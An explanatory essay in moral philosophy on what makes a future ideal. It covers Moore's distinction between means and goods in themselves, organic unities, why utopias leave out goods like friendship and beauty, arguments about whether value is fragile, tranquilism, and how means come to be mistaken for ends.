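# Describing an ideal future: what is good in itself and what is only necessary

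## What does it mean to call a future ideal?

An ideal future is a state of the world that someone holds up as very good, either as a goal or as a standard for judging other futures. Religious heavens and political utopias are examples, and most long-term plans rest on some vaguer picture of the same kind. Philosophers who study value ask which features of such a future are good in themselves, and which are included only because, as the world now works, people cannot get anything good without them. The modern form of this question owes much to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958), whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) ends with a chapter, *The Ideal*, on what the best things are.

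An invented description will help, short enough to carry in the head:

> Nobody falls ill and nobody is poor. Peace between nations is secure. People are free to say what they think and to live as they choose. There is work for everyone, and every child goes to school.

Most people would sign up for this. But do they want each item for itself?

Schooling is the clearest example of something valued mainly for what it leads to. Parents send children to school to learn, and a child who learned the same things without school would miss little except the company. Jobs are nearly as clear an example. People work for the wage, and others need what the work provides, such as bread and working drains. Once nobody needs the wage or the work, the remaining value is the satisfaction of doing something well, which a job may or may not provide. Ending poverty matters because it spares people hunger and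 worry, and because of what they can then do.

Health, peace and freedom are harder to classify. A disease that never hurt, killed or hindered anyone would hardly be worth curing, which suggests that people want health mostly to avoid what illness does to them. Peace seems similar, since an uninhabited planet is perfectly peaceful, yet its peace doesn't seem valuable. Still, plenty of people would say that being healthy or free is good in itself, and some philosophers agree. William Frankena's list of things good for their own sake, one of the longest, includes health, peace and freedom. The list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces, omits schools, jobs and incomes but includes knowledge and experiences of achievement. Moore took the opposite view of freedom, writing that it has no value in itself, even though possibly nothing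 very good can exist in this world without it.

One way to find what is good in itself is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we go on to ask why their being pleased is good, sooner or later the only answer is "it just is". Everything earlier in the chain is good only because it leads to that last thing, so the earlier steps add no value of their own to a future. If schooling is good only because it leads to knowledge, and knowledge only because it leads to enjoyment, then a world without schools is exactly as good as one with them, provided it has the same enjoyment.

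Some philosophers deny that a chain of means must end in something good in itself. John Dewey thought any timeless list of ends is a mistake, because what is an end in one setting is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that nothing is good in itself, since we could never know that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that something might be good in itself even if we don't know whether anything is. That seems right, but it is little help to someone who needs to know in order to judge a proposed ideal.

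### Means, constituents and two kinds of value

A *means* is something valuable only because it causes, or makes possible, something else that is good. A bus ride to a friend's house is a means, because you would lose nothing if you could wake up already there. The definition includes "makes possible" to cover things like freedom. Suppose you lend your house for a year to a struggling artist, who wastes the year. Many people would say the loan was still good because it gave him an opportunity, even though nothing good came of it. Much of what people value in freedom may be opportunity of this sort.

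A *constituent* is a part that a valuable whole needs in order to be that whole, even if the part has no value alone. For example, the pause before a punchline is only a second of silence by itself, but without it the joke would be a different and worse one. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his book, Moore distinguishes constituents from means by asking what would happen if the laws of nature were different. The friend's company could then exist without the bus ride, but no change in those laws would let the same joke exist without its pause.

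Means and constituents are easy to confuse because we "need" both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore gave knowledge little or no value by itself, yet held that it is a necessary component of something very valuable, the appreciation of beauty that really exists. On that view, the school in the sample future is a means, and the knowledge acquired there can be a constituent. A designer who found a way to provide that knowledge without the school would lose nothing of value, but one who also removed the knowledge, thinking it equally worthless in itself, would destroy the appreciation.

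*Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. The pleasure of a hot bath on a cold evening is a typical example, and many philosophers since Plato have counted pleasure as intrinsically good. Moore came to hold a strict version of the idea, in which a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so anything exactly like it must be equally good.

A thing has *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake, whether or not that value depends only on the thing's own nature. Most grandchildren would refuse to swap their grandmother's wedding ring for a perfect copy. They prize the ring because it was hers, not as a means to anything else, and no inspection of the ring would reveal that fact about its history. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) defends the possibility that final value can depend on such facts, using the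 cases of an original work of art and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. It also considers the objection that the dress is only a means, valuable because it gives its owner an indirect link with a person. Another reply, in the spirit of the philosopher W. D. Ross, is that the value belongs to the *fact* that the ring was hers, and the ring's value only derives from it.

The distinction between intrinsic and final value doesn't matter for most of the sample future, but it does matter when something's value depends on its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example, taken from environmental ethics, of a wilderness that is valuable because no human has touched it. A future with that wilderness could differ in final value from a future with a replanted forest, even if the two forests were identical tree for tree. Many writers use "intrinsic" for both kinds of value, so a claim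 that something has intrinsic value may mean only that it is worth having for its own sake.

### Three senses of "ideal"

With these terms, we can ask what someone means by calling the sample future ideal. Moore found three meanings of the word, all of which imply that the state of things is good in itself to a much higher degree than most.

The *Absolute Good* is the best state of things conceivable, with no law of nature held fixed. A correct idea of heaven would be an idea of this. The *Human Good* is the best state of things that could be brought about in this world, and it is what utopian writers try to describe. A utopian may be wrong about what is possible, and may assume things that no one could ever do, but always treats some things as ruled out by nature. People also call a state of things ideal when they mean only that it is *good in itself in a high degree*, without claiming that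 it is the best conceivable or the best possible. An evening with close friends could be ideal in this sense.

The sample future is clearly an attempt to describe the Human Good, because it includes schools and full employment. Someone who could have anything, including different laws of nature, would ask for neither. Schools and full employment make sense only if children are still born ignorant and people still have to work to make things like bread.

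Moore claimed that nobody can determine what the Absolute Good or the Human Good is without first determining which things are good in themselves to a high degree, and how good they are. For the Absolute Good, this is because no natural law limits the choice, so one conceivable state can be better than another only because of the worth of what it contains. A person with no view about that worth cannot compare the states.

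Moore explains in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that identifying the Human Good takes two kinds of knowledge. We have to know what can be secured, which is a matter of causes, and what would be worth securing. A planner with a complete list of the futures people could bring about, and instructions for reaching each one, would have all the causal knowledge she needed. She still could not choose from the list without deciding which of the contents are worth having and which matter more than others. (Moore thought that people who describe utopias usually decide this badly, by leaving out great goods and by counting mere means as goods.) Judging what is good in itself, however, does not require causal knowledge. A person can judge that friendship is good in itself without knowing whether any future will have much of it.

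This is of limited help in identifying the Absolute Good. Moore allowed that the best conceivable state might consist entirely of qualities we cannot imagine. We can compare only things we can bring to mind, so nobody can assert or deny that the best state is like that. But people can compare the wholes they can put together from things they know, and claim that one is better than any rival proposed so far. That is more modest than a claim of perfection, and probably the most that the author of any ideal should claim.

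To judge which things are good in themselves, Moore imagined each thing existing quite alone and asked whether it would still be good. He thought the resulting judgements were known without inference from anything else, though he did not think them infallible. Many philosophers reject this, some because they doubt that truths about value can be known in this way, and some because it leaves people who disagree with nothing to do except, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* puts it, "register their disagreement and pass on". The worry is serious, but it does not affect the point about the planner, because someone who thinks that judgements of value need arguments will have to produce those arguments before she can rank anything on the list.

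### Why the value of a whole is hard to add up

Moore argued that we cannot rank futures by adding up the values of the things each one contains. His reason was what he called the principle of organic unities. An *organic unity* is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The term concerns only value, so the whole need not be alive, and its parts need not keep one another going as the heart and lungs do.

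His main example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought has great intrinsic value. The object has comparatively little value when no one is aware of it, and many people would say it has none. Consciousness doesn't seem to supply the rest, because being conscious of a blank wall is worth very little, even though there is nothing bad about the wall to lower the total. The consciousness and the beautiful object therefore seem to be worth little by themselves but a great deal together.

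The inference to resist at this point is that each part must secretly have been valuable all along. Moore compares it to concluding, from the fact that a pair of stones is two, that each of the stones is two. On his view a part keeps exactly the value it had outside the whole, even if that value is nil, and the extra belongs to the combination. In *The Ideal* he gave this extra a name. The value of a thing *as a whole* is what arises solely from combining its parts. Its value *on the whole* is the total:

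**value on the whole = value as a whole + the values of the parts**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the beautiful object and bare consciousness are each worth 1 by themselves, and that the consciousness of the beautiful object is worth 20. The parts account for 2, so the combination adds 18. If the object vanishes, only bare consciousness remains, so the loss is 19, even though the object by itself was worth only 1.

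The amount that the combination adds can also be negative. C. D. Broad's example was two pleasant tunes that make a horrible noise when played together. If each tune is worth 5 and the noise is worth −4, the combination contributes −14. Moore's hard case was punishment. Suppose a person's wickedness is worth −10, the pain of punishment is worth −6, and, as believers in retribution think, it is fitting for the two to occur together, which adds 11. The total is −5, which is still bad, and Moore saw no reason to think that such a combination is ever positively good. But it is less bad than the −10 of unpunished wickedness. Even someone who rejects his view of punishment can use the formula to say that a combination improves matters while still counting the pain as an evil.

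This means we can't reliably judge the sample future by scoring its six items separately and adding up the scores. Universal schooling and freedom, for example, might each be worth nothing alone but still be part of a way of living that is worth a great deal. The best future also may not contain every good thing. As with the tunes, a world might be better without some good than with it.

In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998), Thomas Hurka contrasts Moore's reading with one Christine Korsgaard has defended, in which the parts themselves change in value when they enter a whole. On this reading, the consciousness of beauty is still worth 20, but the beautiful object might be worth 19 while someone is admiring it and 1 when no one is. Both readings can give the same totals, so the choice between them may not matter much for ranking futures. But it does affect what attitude seems right toward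 the parts. If deserved pain becomes good, the proper response to it is simple satisfaction, but if it stays bad inside a better whole, some sorrow is also appropriate. Moore's reading seems closer to what most people would think decent.

Other philosophers doubt the principle. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* argues against it, partly by examining malicious pleasure in another's misfortune, a standard example of such a unity. Noah Lemos defends Moore's position in *A Defense of Organic Unities* (2015). The doubters want to keep addition, which is reasonable, because a rule that lets the value of a whole be anything gives little guidance. But addition also needs a rule about what to count. Three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 should total 60. The pairs are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, so counting every part brings the total to 180. Defenders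 of addition therefore have to count only certain basic items, and several have tried to say which items are basic. In the sample future, this is not obvious. Someone who awards points for the end of poverty and more points for work that pays everyone a living wage may well have counted the same good twice.

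## Why do descriptions of ideal states leave out great goods?

The description of the sample future doesn't mention anyone falling in love or listening to music. Its author presumably had nothing against either and just didn't think of them. Moore thought most proposed ideals have gaps like this. In *The Ideal* he traced them to two habits, one common among philosophers and the other among writers of utopias.

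Philosophers who describe a perfect state tend to look for the single best thing and then fill the state with it. Some have chosen perfect knowledge and others perfect love. They assume that if love is better than knowledge, a world of love alone must be better than a world with both. But two great goods together are often worth more than the better one alone, so ranking love above knowledge is no reason to leave knowledge out.

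Utopian writers start from the present world and remove its worst evils, without considering carefully how good the rest is. Most of the sample future was written this way, by removing illness, poverty, war and censorship, which leaves mainly work and school. It does not mention affection between people or the enjoyment of beauty, which Moore thought were by far the most valuable things we know.

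A utopian can justify leaving out a good thing by arguing that it would spoil the whole, as one pleasant tune can spoil another, or that it is impossible to get. Neither excuse works for friendship. It doesn't seem to spoil peace or health, and people who had managed to end war could presumably make friends. Moore likewise complained that utopians omit goods that look no harder to achieve than many of the changes they recommend.

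Moore's own list is short, and someone who agrees with Frankena might say that it leaves out a great good too. Frankena's list includes experiences of achievement, for example.

### The purely spiritual heaven

Moore's main example of a philosopher's omission is a heaven without matter. The philosophers he had in mind agreed with him that pleasure is not the only good. But they regarded matter as imperfect or even evil, so they concluded that a perfect existence would be purely spiritual.

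In *The Ideal*, Moore agrees with these philosophers that every great good involves a mind, and that matter by itself is worth little or nothing. But they also accepted that the appreciation of beauty is good, and Moore asks what that appreciation consists of. When someone watches the sun go down over the sea, we judge her enjoyment of that particular red, and of the light on the water, to be good. Taking away the colours and shapes would not make her enjoyment purer, because she would have nothing left to enjoy. We would have to judge whatever remained afresh, as a different thing.

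Leaving out the body also takes something away from affection. In every friendship we know of, people love each other's looks, words and actions as well as their minds. Moore found it hard to imagine affection for a mind with no bodily expression, and so far as he could imagine it, such affection seemed to be worth less.

This argument shows only that a perfect state would include *awareness* of material qualities, so the sea itself could be imaginary. Moore had a separate reason for wanting real objects. He imagined one person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that she wrongly believes are real. He thought this would be much worse than the same life with real objects, partly because the scenery and the people would be missing, and partly just because her beliefs would be false.

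A purely spiritual heaven might still be best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purely spiritual state is worth 100 and the enjoyment of sunsets is worth 20. Together they are worth 120, plus or minus any value that comes from combining them. Leaving out the sunsets is an improvement only if combining the two takes away more than 20. Moore said that nobody had even tried to show this, and that we are entitled to include the sunsets until somebody shows it.

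A monk might defend leaving out other goods by saying that devotion to God has to be undivided and that any other interest ruins it. This is the right kind of argument, since it concerns the value of the whole. But it seems to rely on human attention being limited, and we describe the Absolute Good without holding any law of nature fixed. For the same reason, the monk can't object that bodies get hungry and ill. He would have to say that even a mind with unlimited attention would be worse for noticing a sunset, which is much harder to believe.

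Moore presumes that adding a good thing improves a whole unless someone shows otherwise. His own principle of organic unities weakens that presumption, because the more often goods spoil one another, the less safely we can assume that a new one will help. But the presumption that leaving a good out will help seems even weaker.

### What remains after the evils have gone

In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill describes imagining a utopia of the other sort completed. He had wanted to reform the world since he was fifteen and had staked his happiness on it. In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty and already in low spirits, he supposed that all the changes he was working for could happen at that instant and asked himself, "would this be a great joy and happiness to you?" He answered "No!", and a depression followed that lasted through the winter.

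Mill's answer is by itself poor evidence against the reforms, since a depressed person might say no to almost anything. He was also asking whether success would make *him* happy, and a reform can be worth having even if the reformer doesn't benefit. But he then asked a harder question about everyone else: if the reformers succeeded, and every person were free and physically comfortable, would the pleasures of life still be pleasures without struggle and hardship to keep them up? He even worried that music would run out, because an octave has only so many notes and he thought composers must already have found most of the beautiful combinations.

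Mill found his answer in Wordsworth's poems, which he read in the autumn of 1828. They gave him a pleasure in natural scenery, and in the feelings it arouses, that did not depend on anything being wrong with the world. Improving people's circumstances would make this pleasure richer. Until his depression, Mill writes, he had given almost all his attention to people's outward circumstances and to training them to think and act. If Moore is right about what the greatest goods are, Mill's programme had left one of them out, and he noticed this only after he had imagined the programme complete.

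George Orwell doubted that anyone could fill such gaps. In *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), which he signed John Freeman, he discusses H. G. Wells's utopias, which have no war, dirt, disease or overwork. He says everyone wants to be rid of these things, yet hardly anyone wants to live in Wells's world. He also finds the lives of Jonathan Swift's Houyhnhnms, wise horses without human failings, dreary. But he finds the happiness of the poor Cratchit family in *A Christmas Carol* convincing, because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

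The comparison is good, but Orwell draws a stronger conclusion from it than he needs. He suggests that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from something else. Mill's pleasure in Wordsworth looks like a counterexample. Also, most of Orwell's evidence comes from books, and what is dull to read about may not be dull to live through. A novel about a contented marriage would probably be tedious, but plenty of people in contented marriages don't find them tedious.

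Orwell ends by saying that the real aim of socialism is human brotherhood rather than happiness. He thinks people risk prison and torture for a world in which human beings love one another, not for central heating. Such love is close to the affection that Moore ranked among the greatest goods, and it is more than the absence of an evil.

In his 2021 essay *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives three reasons why descriptions of utopias put people off. They sound dull because they contain no conflict. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life in detail has to describe a particular life, and most readers would want a different one. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned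 community whose members work four hours a day, eat well and spend the rest of their time on things like music and tennis. Karnofsky agrees that each detail would be an improvement for most people, but when he pictured the whole, he saw fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

Karnofsky also tried to measure the appeal of utopias. He collected descriptions from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people, recruited through the online survey service Positly, to rate them on a five-point scale. No utopia averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was one he had written himself, in which people may do anything that doesn't interfere with others and can afford whatever they want. A utopia centred on government scored very low, although most respondents were on the political left.

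Single features scored much higher than whole utopias. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. All three describe the absence of something bad. Respondents agreed about which evils they wanted gone, but were much less enthusiastic about any particular description of life without them.

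This fits Moore's complaint but doesn't prove it. A full description gives people more to object to than a single sentence does, so it might score lower even if it left out nothing important. The description of the winning utopia also specified that everyone is happy and has strong friendships, so we can't tell from its score how much of the appeal came from the freedom.

A utopian might reply that Moore was being unfair, because a description can take goods like friendship and music for granted if it changes little about present life. Karnofsky describes a world exactly like ours except that cancer doesn't exist, and that world obviously still has both, even though the description mentions neither. But friendships depend on many features of present life, and the more of those features a writer changes, the less safe it is to assume that friendship will survive. In *Walden Two*, the community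 raises children collectively, and thanking someone personally is taboo. A writer who changes that much needs to explain what happens to affection.

### How much does one omission cost?

Suppose someone proposes a future with five goods, say happiness, friendship, knowledge, freedom and beauty, and scores each from 0 to 1. The first four get 1, but there is little beauty, so beauty gets 0.1. How good is the future overall?

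Averaging the scores gives a total value of 0.82, which makes the shortage of beauty a modest flaw, but multiplying them gives 0.1, which means the shortage removes nine-tenths of the value. Multiplying treats value as an extreme case of organic unity, in which each good is worth nothing unless all the others are present.

Some goods seem so essential that a future missing just one of them would lose nearly all its worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). His clearest case is consciousness. If machines went on making discoveries after the last conscious being had gone, most people, Moore included, would say that almost nothing of value was left.

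Yudkowsky's other cases are less clear. In one, minds have everything that people value except a dislike of repetition, so they replay a single wonderful experience until the end of time. In another, people have the feeling of finding love or helping a friend, but none of it really happens. Yudkowsky thought that most of the value would be gone in each case. But someone who thinks pleasure is the only good will see nothing wrong with the repeated experience, provided it stays as pleasant. Moore described an eternal dreamer much like the people in the second case, and he thought she would have a great good and lack only a still greater one. On his view, losing contact with reality makes a life much worse, but it doesn't make everything else in it nearly worthless.

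Boredom is useful because a mind that repeats itself forever stops learning, so it might survive in many kinds of mind even if nobody set out to preserve it. That would make its loss less likely, but wouldn't change how bad the loss would be.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" that would delight most people. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and animals suffer very little. The paper argues that this future could still fall far short of the best one humanity could achieve, and that the people living in it might never notice.

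They argue partly from history. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with serious wrongs, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. A happy future could contain a mistake that is just as hard to see. Its people might be wrong about what makes a life go well and fill the world with blissful beings who know nothing and have no friends. That world would lack most of the possible value if knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. If only experience matters, the mistake would be to fill the world with rich and varied lives, using resources that could have supported more bliss. The future might also contain conscious computer programs that people treat as property.

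The historical examples are a little off the point, since slavery was an evil rather than a missing good. Their example of size is closer to Moore's complaint. If a galaxy full of happy people is billions of times better than a solar system full of them, then a civilisation that stays in its solar system omits nearly all the good it could contain, though nobody in it has any reason to feel that something is missing. This is an omission only if it is a loss when happy people never come to exist, and many people think it isn't.

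Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a few flaws could so greatly reduce a future's value. In the model, that value is the product of several factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 999 in 1,000 scores about 0.48.

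When the five factors are multiplied, as in this model, only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of that 1-in-1,000 future. If value were the average of the factors instead, about 69% would. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that gets one thing right may be more likely to get others right. If all five factors always moved together, the 1.5% figure would rise to about 13%.

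Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain. They suggest her wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That seems right about pain but less plausible about missing goods. Someone who has never cared for paintings, and whose life is otherwise splendid, hasn't lost nine-tenths of what makes life worth living. If losing a good entirely would take away only a third of a life's value, its factor can't fall below two-thirds, so a score like 0.1 is impossible.

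### Does adding instead of multiplying help?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a view that adds values together can be just as demanding as one that multiplies them, when there is no limit to how much value there can be.

Suppose each region of space contributes its own value to the total, whatever happens elsewhere. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Filling the other galaxies with pleasant lives would not be enough either, if the best use of a given amount of matter and energy is far better than almost any other use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely because a few experiences seem far better than the rest. They mention a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second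 most intense. This is weak support, because intensity is not the same as value and the ratings are guesses.

Moore would have objected to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that each region contributes the same amount of value whatever the others contain. Under his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so the ten-billionth copy of the best possible galaxy might add very little.

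Another objection is that value has an upper limit, so that a good enough future gets close to it and more galaxies hardly matter. This doesn't help much if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and has so much going on in it already, that all of humanity's efforts would change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve relating goods to total value is nearly a straight line, so each extra galaxy would still add almost as much value as the one before.

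The limit therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Then a lot depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), and that *x* units of bad count against a future by the same amount. This invented formula approaches 1 without reaching it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and none of bad.

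| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Score good and bad separately, then subtract | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Subtract bad from good, then score the result | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

If we score good and bad separately, a small amount of bad greatly reduces a future's value. For a civilisation spread across all the reachable stars, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things could be enough to lose half the possible value. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before scoring, many futures come out nearly as good as the best, which is what the defender of the common-sense utopia wanted. But this method also implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant solar system would turn the whole thing into a great future. This is hard to believe,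 as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge.

They don't claim to have ruled out every forgiving view, and they admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. They define one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and human extinction is better than getting the second for certain. So if the common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best future, we should give it up for a coin toss between the best future and extinction, which few people would accept.

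Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that our intuitions here are mistaken. This may not follow, because their definition assumes that a person's choices between gambles show how much better she thinks one outcome is than another. Someone might believe that the best future is a thousand times better than the common-sense utopia and still refuse to risk everyone's lives to get it. She would agree that the utopia falls far short of the best, and reject only the claim about what to choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill also leave aside views on which we cannot rank some pairs of futures. Moore, who thought it humanly impossible to say which state is best, might have doubted that we can rank them all.

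Even if they are right, a small fraction of the best need not be small in any ordinary sense. Moorhouse makes this point himself in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers. He says a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best possible one may sound barren, but the joy and discovery in it would be real and could exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. One reader asked why anyone should aim for a target that humanity will probably miss, when we could steadily improve the society we have. That is a fair question about what to do, but we would still need to be able to tell whether a change is an improvement. A reformer who has forgotten about friendship, for example, may not notice when her changes damage it.

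### If nothing is missing when nothing hurts

Everything so far assumes that a state can lack something even if nobody in it is dissatisfied. Some philosophers who give priority to reducing suffering deny this. According to Lukas Gloor's essay *Tranquilism* (2017), an experience is as good as it can be for a person so long as she has no craving for it to change. If one person is sitting on a bench, perfectly content, and another is overjoyed at a concert, and neither wants anything about the moment to be different, a tranquilist says that they are doing equally well. Most people would say that the second is having the better time.

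If that is right, an ideal future only requires removing evils, at least as far as people's experiences are concerned, and the sample future had no gap for Moore to complain about. The tranquilist can also explain why a heaven without music *seems* to lack something. We like music, so when we imagine living there we imagine missing it, though the people who live there don't miss it. Mill's story fits as well, since in 1826 he didn't just lack delight. He badly wanted to feel something and couldn't, which is a craving.

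However, the view is hard to satisfy. The sample future has no illness or poverty, but it still allows grief and unrequited love, and a tranquilist would count all of this against it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some views that give special weight to suffering, spreading life to other stars could be a catastrophe no matter how happy most of the settlers were.

The usual objection is that tranquilism makes an empty world as good as any. A lifeless planet has no cravings, so a planet full of delighted people would be no better. Many people find this impossible to accept. A tranquilist can reply that the empty planet seems bleak only because we picture ourselves looking at it. That may account for some of the bleakness, but it doesn't explain why we should be indifferent when a contented person could have a great joy without making anyone worse off.

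Gloor offers tranquilism as an account of the value of experiences and allows that other things may matter too. Someone who accepts tranquilism but also thinks friendship is good apart from how it feels still has to include friendship in her ideal.

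## Why are mere means counted as goods in themselves?

Moore would not have objected to the sample future just because it includes freedom. In *The Ideal* he accepts that anyone who describes the best world we could reach has to include some things that are worthless in themselves, because nothing good could exist without them. Similarly, a description of a good city can include its sewers. He complained that writers of utopias also include things that nobody has shown to be necessary, because they mistake them for goods in themselves. Freedom was his example of something that is at best a means, and he added that it may not lead to anything good at all. People can, for example, use their freedom to watch bad television all day.

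Counting a means as good in itself is harmless as long as the means is necessary. A planner who thinks sewers are good in themselves will build the same sewers as everyone else. But when there is another way to get the same good, the mistake can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that in one future children go to school, and what they learn is worth 30. In another they learn from relatives and neighbours, and what they learn is worth 35. The second future is better, but a planner who gives schools 10 points for their own sake will score the first at 40 and choose it.

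### From "indispensable" to "good"

Moore thought that this mistake often rests on a bad inference, which he describes in *The Ideal*. Applied to freedom, it goes like this:

1. Here and now, nothing good can exist without freedom.
2. Therefore, freedom is good in itself.

Something can be necessary for a good thing without being good in itself. The iron in our blood came from stars that exploded long ago, so no human being could have enjoyed anything without those explosions, but nobody concludes that an exploding star is good in itself. Some necessary things are even bad. Danger is bad, even though there would be no heroic rescues without it.

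The inference is valid only if we add the premise that everything good things depend on is good in itself, and the exploding star is a counterexample. The first claim does imply that we should protect freedom for as long as good things depend on it. That is a strong reason to protect it, and acting on that reason can look exactly like valuing freedom for its own sake.

A means may be necessary only "here and now". Moore points out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that a claim that something has good effects may be true only in certain periods of history, whereas a claim that something is good in itself is always true if it is true at all. For thousands of years, many villages could not have survived without a well. If the villagers had decided that wells were good in themselves, their descendants would still see a reason to dig them after getting tap water.

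Moore thought people make a second mistake almost as often, which is to assume that only possible things can be good in themselves. Someone who longs for one more conversation with her dead grandmother can't have it, but it doesn't follow that the conversation would be worthless.

Freedom may still be good in itself, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the fact that lonely people die younger is a poor reason to think friendship is good in itself, but friendship may well be good in itself. Moore gives us grounds to reject one reason for valuing freedom for its own sake, but there may be other reasons.

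### How a means comes to look like an end

Few people have consciously gone through those two steps, so the mistake must usually come about in some other way. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives a psychological explanation, with money as his main example. At first, money is no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and we want it only for what it will buy. But because it helps us get so many of the things we want, we come to associate it with them, and eventually we may want the money itself. Mill observes that people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and that this desire can keep growing while their interest in what it buys fades. He thought much the same happens with power and fame, although those are also somewhat pleasant from the start.

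*Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) suggests that we can mistake a means for an end whenever the two reliably go together. If we never find one without the other, we get no practice at telling which we want. Biodiversity, for example, is useful to science and keeps ecosystems stable, so people who want to preserve it may not know whether they value it for itself. To find out, Gloor proposes imagining a rare species of rodent that has no effect on anything else and asking whether its extinction would matter.

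Language makes it easier to mistake means for ends. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) notes that we use the word "want" for both. A man may want to save his sister's life and so want to give her penicillin. If he learned that the penicillin would kill her, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but he would still want to save her life.

To make the distinction sharp, Yudkowsky describes an ideal decision-maker. It has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It also has a number for how good each outcome is, called its utility, and a probability for each outcome given each action. It then scores each action:

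**expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)**

Suppose you are thinking of driving to the supermarket for chocolate. Coming home with chocolate is worth 10, coming home without it is worth 0, and there is a 90% chance that the shop has some, so the drive scores 9. If you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the shop's chocolate, the score falls to 0. The calculation gives the drive no value of its own and doesn't include the car keys you need for it.

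We give means a value only to simplify our planning. Nobody can work out every possible outcome before every action, so if being in the car usually leads to chocolate, it saves effort to treat being in the car as good and plan how to get there. This shortcut sometimes fails. Ripping the door off with a steam shovel would get you into the car, but it would be a bad way to start a trip to buy chocolate. On this account, people who mistake a means for an end are still using the shortcut when the reason for it no longer applies.

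Yudkowsky says he rarely sees people treat a means as good in itself when they made the plan themselves. When they hear about the earthquake, they put the keys away. He thinks the mistake is much more common when people talk about values in the abstract, and when a purpose has to pass through large organisations. *Lost Purposes*, which he published the same month, describes a Soviet factory that beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. It also describes a student who needs a degree to get a job, so she works hard at a course she plans to forget right after the exam.

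These examples aren't quite examples of Moore's mistake. The factory's managers made tiny shoes to meet the quota, and didn't have to believe that the shoes were good in themselves. (Yudkowsky gives no source for this story.) His remarks on sword fighting are closer. A student who has learned from someone else when to parry, but not why, may not notice when parrying is pointless. Writers of utopias may often be in the same position. The people who first demanded a school place for every child knew what the children were missing. A later writer can copy the demand without asking what it was for, and would then be satisfied with schools that teach only how to pass tests.

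### Working for points

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) tested whether a pure means can change what people choose. They call such a means a *medium*. It is a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. It has no value in itself, but people can exchange it for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, an online summary of the research, describes one of the experiments, in which students chose between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A second group earned points instead, 60 for the six-minute task and 100 for the seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 for the pistachio. Each task still led to the same ice cream as before, but more than half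 of this group chose the longer task.

Hsee and colleagues attribute such results to three illusions. A medium can make an option look better than it is, because 100 points look better than 60. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, because you are sure to get the points even if you might not get the prize. It can also hide diminishing returns. If every hour of work earns ten points, the tenth hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even when its points buy much less. Spiller and Ariely (2020) describe a related effect with money, in which people respond to the stated amount of a wage even when its buying power is unchanged, so that a 5% raise feels like a raise even if prices have also risen by 5%.

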